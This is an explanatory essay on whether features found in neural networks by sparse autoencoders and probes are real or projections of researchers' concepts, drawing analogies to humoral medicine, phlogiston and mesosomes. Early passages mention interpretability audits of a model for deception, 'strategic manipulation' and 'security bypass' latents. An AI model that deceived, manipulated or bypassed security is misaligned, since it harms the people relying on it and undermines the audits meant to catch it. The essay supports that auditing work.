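# Are the features found in neural networks real, or projections of our own concepts like the four humors?

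## What is a feature, and where could researchers' own concepts enter?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but not how the trained network works. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but it doesn't identify the network's parts, so researchers have to propose what they are. Most often they propose *features*, which are units that the network itself represents and uses. Published examples include features for deception, the Golden Gate Bridge and the end of a line of text.

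Researchers have not settled whether such units belong to the network or to the scheme people use to describe it. The same doubt applies to the four humors, the bodily fluids by which physicians sorted illnesses and temperaments for many centuries. Physicians saw the scheme confirmed in their patients, but medicine later abandoned it. The question matters for neural networks because developers now use features to audit their models. The overview *White-Box Interpretability* lists units labeled "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" among those Anthropic examined when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If such labels reflect researchers' expectations more than the workings of the model, an audit could miss a danger or report one that is not there.

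### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. Just as two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand gives the position of a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where distance and direction still apply.

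Most of the network's neurons, the single entries of the list, don't have one clear meaning, though they are the obvious candidates for meaningful parts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model and found one neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. So researchers turned to *directions*, which can combine many neurons.

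According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks represent concepts as directions. A direction is a fixed vector d of length 1, and the product d·x, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far an activation x extends along d. Under the hypothesis, if d represents a concept, d·x is roughly the strength with which that concept is present, and adding more of d to the activation strengthens the concept in whatever the network does next. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept, so that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of meaningful directions, while the weak version covers only some concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites work showing that the strong version is false for some models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026)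 treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to lie along a curve or surface, called a *concept manifold*, that no single line captures.

A space of two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions, and a space of a thousand has room for a thousand. The *superposition* hypothesis holds that networks get around this limit by letting directions overlap, so that they represent more features than they have dimensions. Here are three directions in two dimensions, with an angle of 120 degrees between any two:

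```
     d2
       \
        \
         o------- d1
        /
       /
     d3
```

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is d1, and measuring it along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero gives the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which identify the right pair but at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no feature were present. Superposition works only if few features are present at a time, a condition that researchers call *sparsity*.

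The picture also shows that an activation alone does not determine the feature strengths that produced it, because strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same point as strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The only reason to prefer the first set is the assumption of sparsity, which does not come from the activation itself.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and mixed neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each indicating a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour a mixed neuron even without superposition.

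### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list z, the *sparse code*:

z = ReLU(Vx + a)

V is a table of learned weights, a is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z gives the strength of one *latent*, and on any particular input nearly all entries are zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

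x ≈ Wz + b

Each column of the table W is the direction of one latent, so Wz is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength, and b is a fixed offset. The columns together form the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − (Wz + b)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared term is the error of the reconstruction. The other term puts a price on every bit of strength in the code, and λ, which the researchers set, fixes the exchange rate between the two. A higher λ gives a code with fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. (Researchers also hold the columns of W at a fixed length, or build their length into the price. Otherwise the SAE could escape the price by making z tiny and W huge.)

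The loss has no term for meaning or for what the network later does with x. Training therefore makes no use of a latent's effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it let them use those effects afterwards as an independent check.

Their network was about as simple as a language model with this kind of layer can be, with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. They chose the SAE partly because it is a weak method. They worried that more powerful algorithms might recover directions from the activations that the network itself cannot use. They took no side on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though similar latents in different networks inclined them to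 think that features have some existence beyond a single model.

Seven months later, the same group showed that the method works on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

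A dictionary can be full of intelligible latents and still leave out much of what the network relies on. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Probes

A probe starts from the category. A researcher picks one, say "this statement is false", collects texts that belong to it and texts that do not, and records the network's activations on both. A linear probe is then a classifier of the form

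p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where w is a direction, b is now a single number, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−t), squeezes any number t into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the text belongs to the category. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the texts inside the category and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also does well on texts that it has never met, then a single direction in the activations is enough to tell the two groups apart, at least for texts of that sort.

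Researchers choose the concept for a probe before they train it to find a direction, but they have to name an SAE latent after training has produced its direction.

### Labels and interventions

To label a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages on which the latent is strongest, and look for what they have in common. A language model often does this last step. Templeton and colleagues show examples drawn from the 20 strongest inputs for each latent they discuss. For the latent they call "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all of the strongest activations fall on mentions of the bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well roughly a thousand of the latent's activations matched the proposed description. Strong activations matched it very well, but weaker ones also occurred on mentions of similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist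 attractions.

That test measures whether the bridge is present when the latent is active, but not whether the latent is active whenever the bridge is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to quantify.

Labels of this kind describe what activates a latent. To find out what the latent does, researchers *intervene*, changing an activation x while the network runs and observing the output. They can add a multiple of a direction v (so that x becomes x + αv), subtract the part of x that lies along v, or swap in an activation from a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a network is completing "the capital of France is", and a researcher replaces one of its activations with the matching one from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris toward Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The swap provides no information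 about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### Present, used, correctly named

Suppose that a team announces a feature for deception. The announcement runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the information is *present*, meaning that someone with access to the activation could work out from it whether deception is going on. An accurate probe supports this modest claim. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed partly by using something that only correlates with its target, such as word frequency when it sorts words into nouns and verbs.

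Whether the network *uses* the information is a causal question, so only an intervention can test it directly. If removing a direction changes the network's behaviour in the expected way, that is evidence of use, but a lack of change doesn't rule out use, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

The remaining claim is that the label is *correct*, which can be false even when the other two claims are true. A direction labeled "lying" might carry information that the network does use, but that information might concern fiction, secrecy, or talk about breaking rules. An intervention that makes the model write more lies would be consistent with several of these descriptions. Templeton and colleagues give a similar caution about their own latents for lying and deception, noting that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

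The three claims are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "feature" both for things inside the network, such as a curve detector, and for things in the world, such as the colour red. The philosophical essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of both uses from well-known interpretability papers and proposes two terms from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is whatever inside the network does the representing, and the *content* is what the vehicle represents. A researcher who correctly identifies a direction as a vehicle can still be wrong about its content.

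Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that is predictive of, and causally relevant to, some concept. This definition covers well whether a concept is present in the network and whether the network uses it. But it takes the concept as given, and in practice a person supplies it, so researchers' own concepts can still enter. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a network may have concepts humans have no words for, and that most research concentrates on the ones people readily understand.

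### Where a researcher's concepts can enter

Researchers' own concepts enter a probe when somebody decides that "deceptive" is a category, draws its boundary and sorts the examples. Sharkey and colleagues write that a probe can find only concepts "that we were already looking for". A probe for deception can succeed even if the network uses quite different categories, such as flattery, bluffing and role-play, as long as some direction separates the chosen examples.

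An SAE needs no categories supplied in advance, which is a large part of its appeal. But its designers do make assumptions about the form of the features. They assume that activations are sums, that each part lies along a fixed direction, that few parts are active at once and that a dictionary of a chosen size will hold them. If the network represents something along a curve, the SAE must still approximate it with straight pieces. The penalty on strength can also lead an SAE to merge features. Imagine two features with perpendicular directions that always occur together, each with strength 1. Two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent pointing along the diagonal rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.4. Merging the pair therefore lowers the penalty, whatever the network does with them. Sharkey and colleagues count this kind of merging among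 the reasons to doubt that a sparser description is always more intelligible.

The third place researchers' concepts could enter is the wording of the label. People looking for what twenty passages have in common will look among the concepts they already have, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that they may project human understanding onto a network that uses unfamiliar concepts. Having a language model write the label adds that model's errors and doesn't solve the problem, because the model learned its vocabulary from human writing.

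Any reported feature has three competing explanations. The network may have learned to compute it, the data or the tool may have produced it, or it may come from the investigator. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which the data made the difference. SAEs trained on activations from ordinary text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on activations from chats did. The lack of a refusal latent in the first kind of SAE was therefore poor evidence about what the network represents. SAEs can also fail to recover features that researchers know to be there.

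The accounts are hard to separate because they often predict the same observations. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. The strength of the response may reflect the network's confidence that the bridge is the topic, or how central the example is. The SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features cleanly. Or the label may be slightly wrong because the latent doesn't represent exactly the bridge.

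## Why did the four humors and other discarded classifications seem real?

Humoral medicine lasted for about two thousand years, and its physicians had evidence for it, though they misinterpreted that evidence. They could see the fluids, they watched patients respond to treatment, and they found a sign of illness in drawn blood that doctors still measure.

### The four fluids

The Greek medical lecture *The Nature of Man* proposes that the body has four constituents: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Robb-Smith, in *Unravelling the Functions of the Blood*, dates it to about 400 BC. In this scheme, people are healthy when the four are well mixed and in the right proportion, and they feel pain when one is too plentiful, too scarce or separated from the rest. The lecturer was arguing against people who thought the body consists of a single substance, and objected that such a body could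 never feel pain and would need only one remedy.

The lecturer also tied each fluid to a season. Phlegm is cold to the touch, and people blow their noses more in winter, so phlegm belongs to winter. Galen, a Greek physician of the second century AD, built the theory into a much larger system that covered personality as well as illness. The Royal College of Physicians' *Science or Superstition* describes how the system joined the fluids to the four elements, seasons and temperaments:

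| Fluid | Qualities | Season | Element | Temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | hot, wet | spring | air | sanguine (cheerful) |
| Yellow bile | hot, dry | summer | fire | choleric (irritable) |
| Black bile | cold, dry | autumn | earth | melancholic (gloomy) |
| Phlegm | cold, wet | winter | water | phlegmatic (sluggish) |

Anyone who classifies things as hot or cold and as wet or dry will get four categories, whatever the body contains. The table of the four humors still looks like a discovery because everything fits into it.

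Galen diagnosed patients by examining their sweat, sputum, vomit, pus, feces and blood, according to Explore Galen. Physicians also considered the patient's age and build and the time of year, then worked out which fluid was in excess and tried to counteract it. *The 4 Humors Erythrocyte Sedimentation* gives two examples. A fever is hot and dry, which pointed to yellow bile, so the physician tried to increase phlegm with cold baths. A head cold pointed to phlegm, so the patient stayed in bed, wrapped up warm, and drank some wine. For back pain, *The Nature of Man* advised opening a vein behind the knee or at the ankle, in the belief that a large vessel ran there from the head along the spine.

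Physicians could not measure the proportions of the four humors separately from the illness they were supposed to explain. They assumed that a sick patient had an imbalance and only had to decide which one.

### Why failures did not count

The lecturer's favourite demonstration used emetics. A man given a phlegm drug vomited phlegm, and a man given a bile drug vomited bile. But a drug was classed as a phlegm drug because it brought up phlegm. If bile followed, that also fitted the theory, which held that a drug drew out the substance that suited it first and then the others.

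Some of the lecture is testable. It predicts that the same emetic, given to the same man in each season, will bring up the most phlegm in winter and the darkest matter in autumn. Even if this were true, it would show only that vomit varies with the season. Elsewhere the lecturer protected the scheme with exceptions. The lecturer expected diseases that began in autumn to end in spring, but said that a disease that outlasted its limit belonged to the whole year. The lecturer also attributed quartan fever, which returns every third day, to black bile and therefore to autumn, and said it would be short at other times of year unless the patient had another illness.

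Physicians could explain the results of treatment just as freely. In *Letters of Guy Patin*, the seventeenth-century Paris physician described a colleague with severe rheumatism whose doctors bled him 64 times in eight months. Then they began to purge him, and he recovered. Patin called people idiots for crediting the purging, because he believed it could work only after bleeding had prepared the body. If the man had died, Patin could have used the same reasoning to say that the bleeding started too late.

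### What bleeding did

Bleeding had effects visible at the bedside. Warner (1980), in *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy*, describes the fever that reached Edinburgh in 1817, with its fast, hard pulse, high temperature and delirium. Bleeding slowed the pulse, lowered the temperature, eased the delirium and let the patient sleep. In a later epidemic, physicians generally took between 20 and 24 ounces, well over half a litre, and stopped when the patient fainted. They wanted to calm an overexcited body, and bleeding did that. Similarly, American Heritage reports that eighteenth-century patients accepted the violent effects of laxatives as evidence that the medicine was doing something.

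The blog post *Neural networks and the human body*, which compares interpretability in general with humoral medicine, attributes false theories partly to a lack of causal experiments. But physicians constantly bled patients, which was a causal intervention. They lacked a comparison whose result would have been different if humoral theory were false.

The effects of bleeding could not show which theory was right, because supporters of at least three theories could count the same calmer patient as a success. Robb-Smith relates that the Greek physician Erasistratus largely rejected the humors and blamed disease on overfilled veins, which also justified bleeding. In *The Open Body Closed*, Drakman (2024) studied 8,807 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors from 1820 to 1900. Many of these doctors bled their patients but hardly mentioned humors. A word search found yellow bile and black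 bile four times each, and "balance" only twice, both times about bookkeeping. The doctors thought of the body as a system of flows and bled patients to clear blockages. The reports cover only one country, and Drakman uses the word counts to illustrate what she found by reading them.

Comparing groups of patients gave doctors only limited evidence about whether bloodletting worked. In 1828 the Paris physician Pierre Louis published an analysis of 77 people with pneumonia, all of whom had been in perfect health when they fell ill, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* reports that 18 of the 41 patients whom doctors bled in the first four days died, compared with 9 of the 36 whom they bled later. Louis concluded that bleeding had very little effect on the disease. But doctors had bled every patient, so the figures compare early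 bleeding with late bleeding and don't directly show how patients would have fared without it.

In Leipzig, by contrast, patients who were bled died less often. Wunderlich, in *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia*, reported in 1857 that 3 of 47 patients treated by bleeding died (about 6 percent), compared with 13 of the 76 who lost no blood at all (about 17 percent). If doctors avoided bleeding their weakest patients, the bled group would have done better even if bleeding was useless or somewhat harmful. Assigning patients by lot would have removed this problem. *The ‘bloody Moloch’* recounts that around 1643 the Flemish physician Joan Baptista van Helmont challenged the followers of Galen to divide fever patients by lot and compare treatment with and without bleeding.

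### How the scheme lost its hold

No single experiment ended humoral medicine. William Harvey's demonstration in 1628 that blood circulates changed little at the time, though it looks decisive now because it contradicted Galen's account of blood ebbing and flowing. Robb-Smith explains that Harvey couldn't say what so much circulating blood was for, and his contemporaries saw his work as one more philosophical theory. Mechanical accounts of the body reshaped medicine in the eighteenth century, and in the early nineteenth Paris physicians began to rely less on ancient authority and more on physical examination and counting. The humors faded from the Swedish reports decades before bacteriologists could offer microbes as an explanation.

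Bleeding declined too, but many doctors still defended it in principle. Warner describes how Edinburgh physicians of the 1850s, who rarely bled anyone, explained the change. William Alison, the senior figure among them, argued that around 1830 inflammatory diseases had changed from a strong type, which required bleeding, to a weak type, which could not tolerate it. This theory justified both the earlier bleeding and the decision to stop. Others thought human bodies had weakened, and blamed tobacco, railways or town life.

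Alison had evidence that pneumonia patients treated by homeopaths, who did no bleeding, were recovering unexpectedly well. Alison concluded that pneumonia must have changed, although the obvious conclusion is that pneumonia patients had never needed bleeding.

### The layers in the glass

Blood, phlegm and yellow bile are easy to find in a body, but modern physiology has no fluid that corresponds to black bile. The Swedish hematologist Robin Fåhraeus proposed that physicians came to believe in all four humors because they had seen them in a vessel of drawn blood.

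Robb-Smith describes how a good quantity of blood separates when it stands in a tall container. A clear yellow fluid forms in the upper part and a dark red, almost black jelly collects at the bottom, with a thin layer of bright red blood at the surface. In many diseases, a pale, greenish-white layer also separates from the jelly. The yellow fluid would be yellow bile, the dark jelly black bile, the bright red layer blood and the pale layer phlegm. Later writers roughly agree on these matches but not on the order of the layers. *The 4 Humors Erythrocyte Sedimentation* puts the yellow layer on top, with the red beneath a gray plug.

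The blood does separate into layers, but the procedure produces them, and blood moving through a living body has none. In *Purging*, Seufert (1999) identifies the blackish layer as densely packed red cells and the bright red layer as a fluid that also contains red cells. If Fåhraeus was right, physicians counted red cells as two different humors.

The pale layer did carry information about the patient. Fåhraeus found that red cells stick together in stacks like piles of coins, and that the stacks are larger and more clustered in people who are severely ill. Clusters sink faster than single cells, which leaves a pale layer above them. Doctors still measure the rate of sinking as a sign of inflammation. Copley (1989), in *Robin Fåhraeus*, reports that physicians took the layer as proof that the amount of phlegm had increased, and that they bled patients to remove it. Healthy pregnant women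 have the layer too, so physicians drew large amounts of blood from them, which became deadly when combined with childbirth. Red cells normally sink fast in horses' blood, and the Swedish army gathered its horses for "bleeding meetings".

Fåhraeus's idea is much weaker as an account of where the scheme came from. *The Nature of Man* never mentions blood left to stand. Its evidence comes from vomit, touch and wounds, and its closest remark is that a dying man's blood runs red at first and later looks more like phlegm and bile. Robb-Smith, who favours the idea, finds the first description of the pale layer in Galen, more than five centuries later. The number four could have come from the Greek doctrine of four elements instead. *Erythrocyte Sedimentation in Artificial Plasmas* presents it as fact that the layers were the basis of humoral theory, while Seufert says, more accurately, only that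 Fåhraeus "speculated". It is a guess that the layers inspired the scheme, but they explain well why it kept looking true to physicians who bled people every day.

### Phlogiston, mesosomes and the Golgi apparatus

Other discarded categories failed differently. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it into the air. They thought that metals lose phlogiston when they rust and that animals give it off when they breathe. The theory explained many observations, such as why a candle goes out under a jar. According to the theory, the air in the jar can absorb no more phlogiston. Charcoal burns almost completely, so chemists thought it was rich in phlogiston. They believed that heating a metal's rust with charcoal restores the metal because the charcoal passes its phlogiston to the rust.

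Metals gain weight when they rust, which was a problem for the phlogiston theory. In the 1770s and 1780s Antoine Lavoisier explained burning, rusting and breathing by the uptake of oxygen, and chemists abandoned phlogiston. They still group a candle flame, a rusting nail and a breathing animal together as examples of oxidation, although the three look nothing alike. The phlogiston chemists had identified a real group of processes but were wrong about what those processes have in common.

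In the 1950s, microbiologists examining bacteria with electron microscopes began to see small folded pockets in the cell membrane. They named them mesosomes and proposed functions for them, such as building the wall between dividing cells, separating copies of the DNA and producing energy. Laboratories repeatedly found them in many species. But the microscopes of the time could not image living cells, so researchers first treated the bacteria with chemicals that fixed their structure in place. When researchers froze bacteria very quickly instead, without the chemicals, mesosomes were rare or absent. By the mid-1980s, most microbiologists had concluded that the chemical treatment had created them.

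Philosophers disagree about what settled the matter. Nicolas Rasmussen, in *Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes* (1993), argued that microbiologists followed no general rule for telling facts from artifacts and changed their standards as they went. Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that agreement among independent methods settled it. Culp's argument depends on the methods being independent. The early laboratories also agreed with each other, because they all used chemical fixation.

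The Golgi apparatus is the opposite case, because many biologists doubted it and it turned out to be real. In 1898 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi described a net of threads inside nerve cells that he had stained with silver. The stain was unpredictable and the shape of the net varied, so for half a century many biologists suspected that the staining created it. As late as 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude argued that it was an artifact formed from fatty material during preparation. In the 1950s electron microscopists found stacks of flattened sacs where the net had appeared. Other researchers extracted the sacs from broken cells and identified their enzymes. Palade later helped to trace newly made proteins through the apparatus.

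### What discarded theories prove

Philosophers use this history to argue about whether a theory's success shows that the things it describes exist. Scientific realists say it does, often arguing that the success of physics would be a miracle if electrons, for example, did not exist. Larry Laudan attacked this inference in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) by listing theories that scientists had once counted as successful but whose central terms, as far as anyone now knows, refer to nothing. The list includes humoral medicine, phlogiston, and the ether (the medium that was supposed to carry light waves). Laudan argued that if so many successful theories were about things that don't exist, success is poor evidence that a theory's terms refer to anything real.

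A realist can remove some names from this list. Humoral medicine explained nearly everything after the fact but predicted very little, and many realists count only theories that successfully predict something new. The ether is harder to dismiss. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a prize competition in Paris. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot at the center of a round disc's shadow, which he considered absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and saw the spot.

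Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of later theories that their evidence would have supported just as well. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that parts of a parent's body send particles to the reproductive organs. He didn't consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. *The Nature of Man* contains an older example. The lecturer refuted people who thought that the body was all blood, all bile or all phlegm, and then defended four fluids, but nobody in that dispute had thought of cells.

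Selective realists accept much of the history but reply that the successful parts of old theories tend to survive. John Worrall noted in 1989 that Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, although physicists later gave up the ether. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos recommend believing in the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Phlogiston theory, for example, correctly grouped burning with rusting. The chemist Gilbert Lewis also observed in 1926 that oxidation does involve the loss of an almost weightless substance, the electron.

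Stanford replies that selective realists identify the working parts of a theory by looking at what survived. Advice to trust those parts is useful only to someone who can identify them in advance. Maxwell, the scientist best placed to judge, would have kept the ether because he thought that light waves had to have a medium. Lewis's remark has the same weakness, since nobody in 1770 could have known that "an almost weightless substance passes out" was the part of the theory to save.

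### Did the temperaments survive?

The humors themselves offer a test of the selective realist's reply, because psychology seems to have kept part of them. In the mid-twentieth century the psychologist Hans Eysenck described personality by two dimensions, which he drew from statistical analysis of questionnaires and ratings. One runs from introverted to extraverted, the other from emotionally stable to unstable. He then placed the ancient temperaments in the four quarters:

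| | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Extraverted** | choleric | sanguine |
| **Introverted** | melancholic | phlegmatic |

The four humors fit the dimensions of extraversion and stability better than they first appear to. Hot fluids correspond to extraverted temperaments and cold fluids to introverted ones, while dry fluids correspond to unstable temperaments and wet fluids to stable ones. It looks as though Galen had found these two dimensions and called them heat and moisture.

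However, chance could easily produce that much agreement. There are 24 ways to put four names into four quarters, and in 8 of them the two pairs of qualities line up with the two dimensions, if either pair may go with either dimension and in either direction. So a random placement would succeed one time in three. Eysenck matched the old descriptions of irritable, gloomy, cheerful and sluggish people to the quarters where such people would fall, rather than placing the names at random.

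The descriptions of the temperaments survived, and they are reasonable observations of how people behave, but noticing that some people are irritable doesn't require a theory of fluids. Neither that theory nor the four types survived. When people are scored on two continuous dimensions, many fall near the middle, where a small difference in score would move them from one temperament to another. The selective realist is therefore right that something lasted, but it was the part of the scheme that depended least on the theory, so its survival gives no reason to think that humoral medicine had found any structure in the body.

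### Different failures, different remedies

A network feature could fail in any of these ways, and the remedy would depend on which. If a latent reliably indicates something but has the wrong name, like the pale layer in a sick patient's blood, researchers should keep it and test the label. They need cases where the signal appears but the label should not apply, as when the layer taken for phlegm appeared in the blood of healthy pregnant women.

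If a feature were like phlogiston, researchers would be right that the network treats certain inputs alike but wrong about why. Looking at more of those inputs would not reveal the mistake, because the grouping is already correct. Researchers would have to trace the network's computation, much as Lavoisier weighed what went into a reaction and what came out.

An SAE latent could also be an artifact of preparation, as the mesosome was. The sparsity penalty merges two features that always occur together, and it will do so every time someone trains an SAE the same way. Repeating the procedure therefore cannot reveal the artifact, but a method without that penalty might.

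Alison's defence of bleeding points to a fault in how people handle evidence that can protect any of these mistakes from correction. If a latent labeled "deception" fires on an honest text, a researcher can always say that the text hints at deception, or that the model is considering it. Sometimes that will be true. Researchers can guard against this fault by writing down beforehand which results would make them give up the label.

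Finally, they could repeat the mistake of Golgi's critics, who took a real structure for an artifact of the silver stain. Like the stain, SAEs miss some features and distort others, so real features can look like artifacts.

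## What would make a category the network's own?

Suppose we train a language model only on the works of Galen and the physicians who followed him. When a case history describes a pale, sluggish patient who falls ill in winter, the text will probably go on to mention white sputum, an excess of phlegm and a warming remedy. A model that classified the patient as phlegmatic early in the passage could predict all three from that one variable, without learning each connection separately. So training could easily produce a phlegmatic feature.

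Whether a concept is true of the world is a separate question from whether it is in a network. Phlegm doesn't govern anyone's temperament, but a researcher studying a model trained on Galen's books could still find a direction for it. If removing that direction made the model's predictions about remedies worse, the researcher who labeled it "phlegmatic" would have made a correct discovery about the model. Oxidation is a sound category in chemistry, but a search for it in this model should fail, because Galen's books do not sort events that way.

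The humors would also be in this network even though no interpretability researcher put them there. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) describes models trained on text as inheriting patterns of human testimony, along with the effects of corrections people made before training. Here nobody had corrected the testimony. The human concepts that researchers find in a language model may have come from its training text, so their familiarity doesn't show that the researchers projected them.

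It is less clear what the feature would represent. It might stand for a kind of patient, or only for the kind of passage in which a Galenic author writes about phlegm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions for representation from Jacqueline Harding. The network must contain information about a property, use that information, and be able to get the property wrong. To test the last condition, a researcher could replace activations from a choleric patient's case history with those from a phlegmatic patient's and see whether the model now predicts warming remedies instead of cold baths. That would be a mistake by Galen's standards, the only ones this model could have learned.

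### Groupings that support prediction

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it "reflects the structure of the natural world" rather than human interests (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*, 2008). For a feature, the relevant structure is the network's computation, but many groupings fit the same evidence.

Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with an invented word. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the first sentence implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

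We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Goodman showed this by pairing "grue" (green before the date and blue after it) with "bleen" (blue before the date and green after it). Someone who grew up with those two words would have to mention a date to define "green", as grue before the date and bleen after it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes Goodman's eventual answer as rather pessimistic. We prefer "green" because it is entrenched in our practices, which could be a historical accident. The same standard would have favored "phlegmatic" in 1500, when that category was well entrenched.

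Every label on a latent has rivals of this sort. Some are as contrived as grue, but *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) gives a natural one. Where people see a plane, an image network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The two descriptions agree on ordinary photographs of airfields, and only a picture of such a tube that isn't a plane, or of a plane that doesn't look like a tube, would separate them. Goodman's gem collectors must wait to tell green from grue, but researchers can make such a picture today if they think of it.

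W. V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that people find green things similar, but not grue things, because evolution favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity led to good predictions. Science then revises these inherited groupings, as when zoologists stopped classing whales as fish. Quine's argument gives people some reason to trust their own categories, but no reason to expect a network to share them. A network's groupings come from training, which adjusts them for the network's task. Buckner discusses image classifiers that respond to patterns people cannot see, and these patterns help predict the correct labels of new photographs. Language models' categories should overlap more with ours, since the people who wrote their training text share our senses and interests.

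Richard Boyd argued that we can infer some properties of a thing from others when it belongs to a real kind, because causes hold the properties of a real kind together. Members of a species, for example, resemble each other because of common descent and interbreeding, even though no single trait is present in all of them. Nothing in a patient holds paleness, winter illness, sluggishness and white sputum together in the way Galen supposed. Mentions of these traits do cluster in Galenic books because the writers believed the theory, so "phlegmatic" is a good category for passages even though it is a poor one for patients.

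If Boyd is right, researchers who study a latent need to find out why its inputs belong together. Later layers may process them all in the same way. Or the inputs may merely tend to contain the same words, without the network making any use of that similarity.

### Can several classifications be right at once?

Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping of no use to a cook. The philosopher John Dupré argues that neither the botanists nor the cook is wrong. In his view, which he calls promiscuous realism, things resemble each other in many real ways, and people with different purposes can pick out different resemblances. But he thinks a classification still has to follow some resemblance that exists.

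In Galen's scheme, phlegm is cold and wet, so a model could represent a phlegmatic patient by adding a "cold" direction to a "wet" one. Suppose these directions are perpendicular and equally strong. An SAE with four latents could rebuild the activations perfectly from either the four qualities (hot, cold, wet and dry) or the four humors. Using the humors takes one active latent instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours them, even if later layers use the qualities.

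A researcher could test what the later layers respond to by subtracting wetness from a phlegmatic patient's activation and leaving the coldness. If they respond to coldness by itself, the model should still predict a warming remedy, though it may no longer predict white sputum. If they respond only to the combination, it should stop predicting the warming remedy too. Both dictionaries sort case histories into four piles equally well, but at most one correctly describes how the model arrives at the remedy.

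In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a more exact standard for when a pattern exists. His example is a picture of 900 dots, printed in blocks of ten black and ten white so that five black bars appear, with random errors added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but it can be shorter to state the rule and then list the exceptions. It takes about 10 bits to say which of 900 dots is wrong, so listing nine errors takes about 90 bits, and stating the rule adds only a little. If half of the dots were set at random, the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. Creatures with other senses might notice patterns that are invisible to us. On this view, a network could have real categories that no person recognizes.

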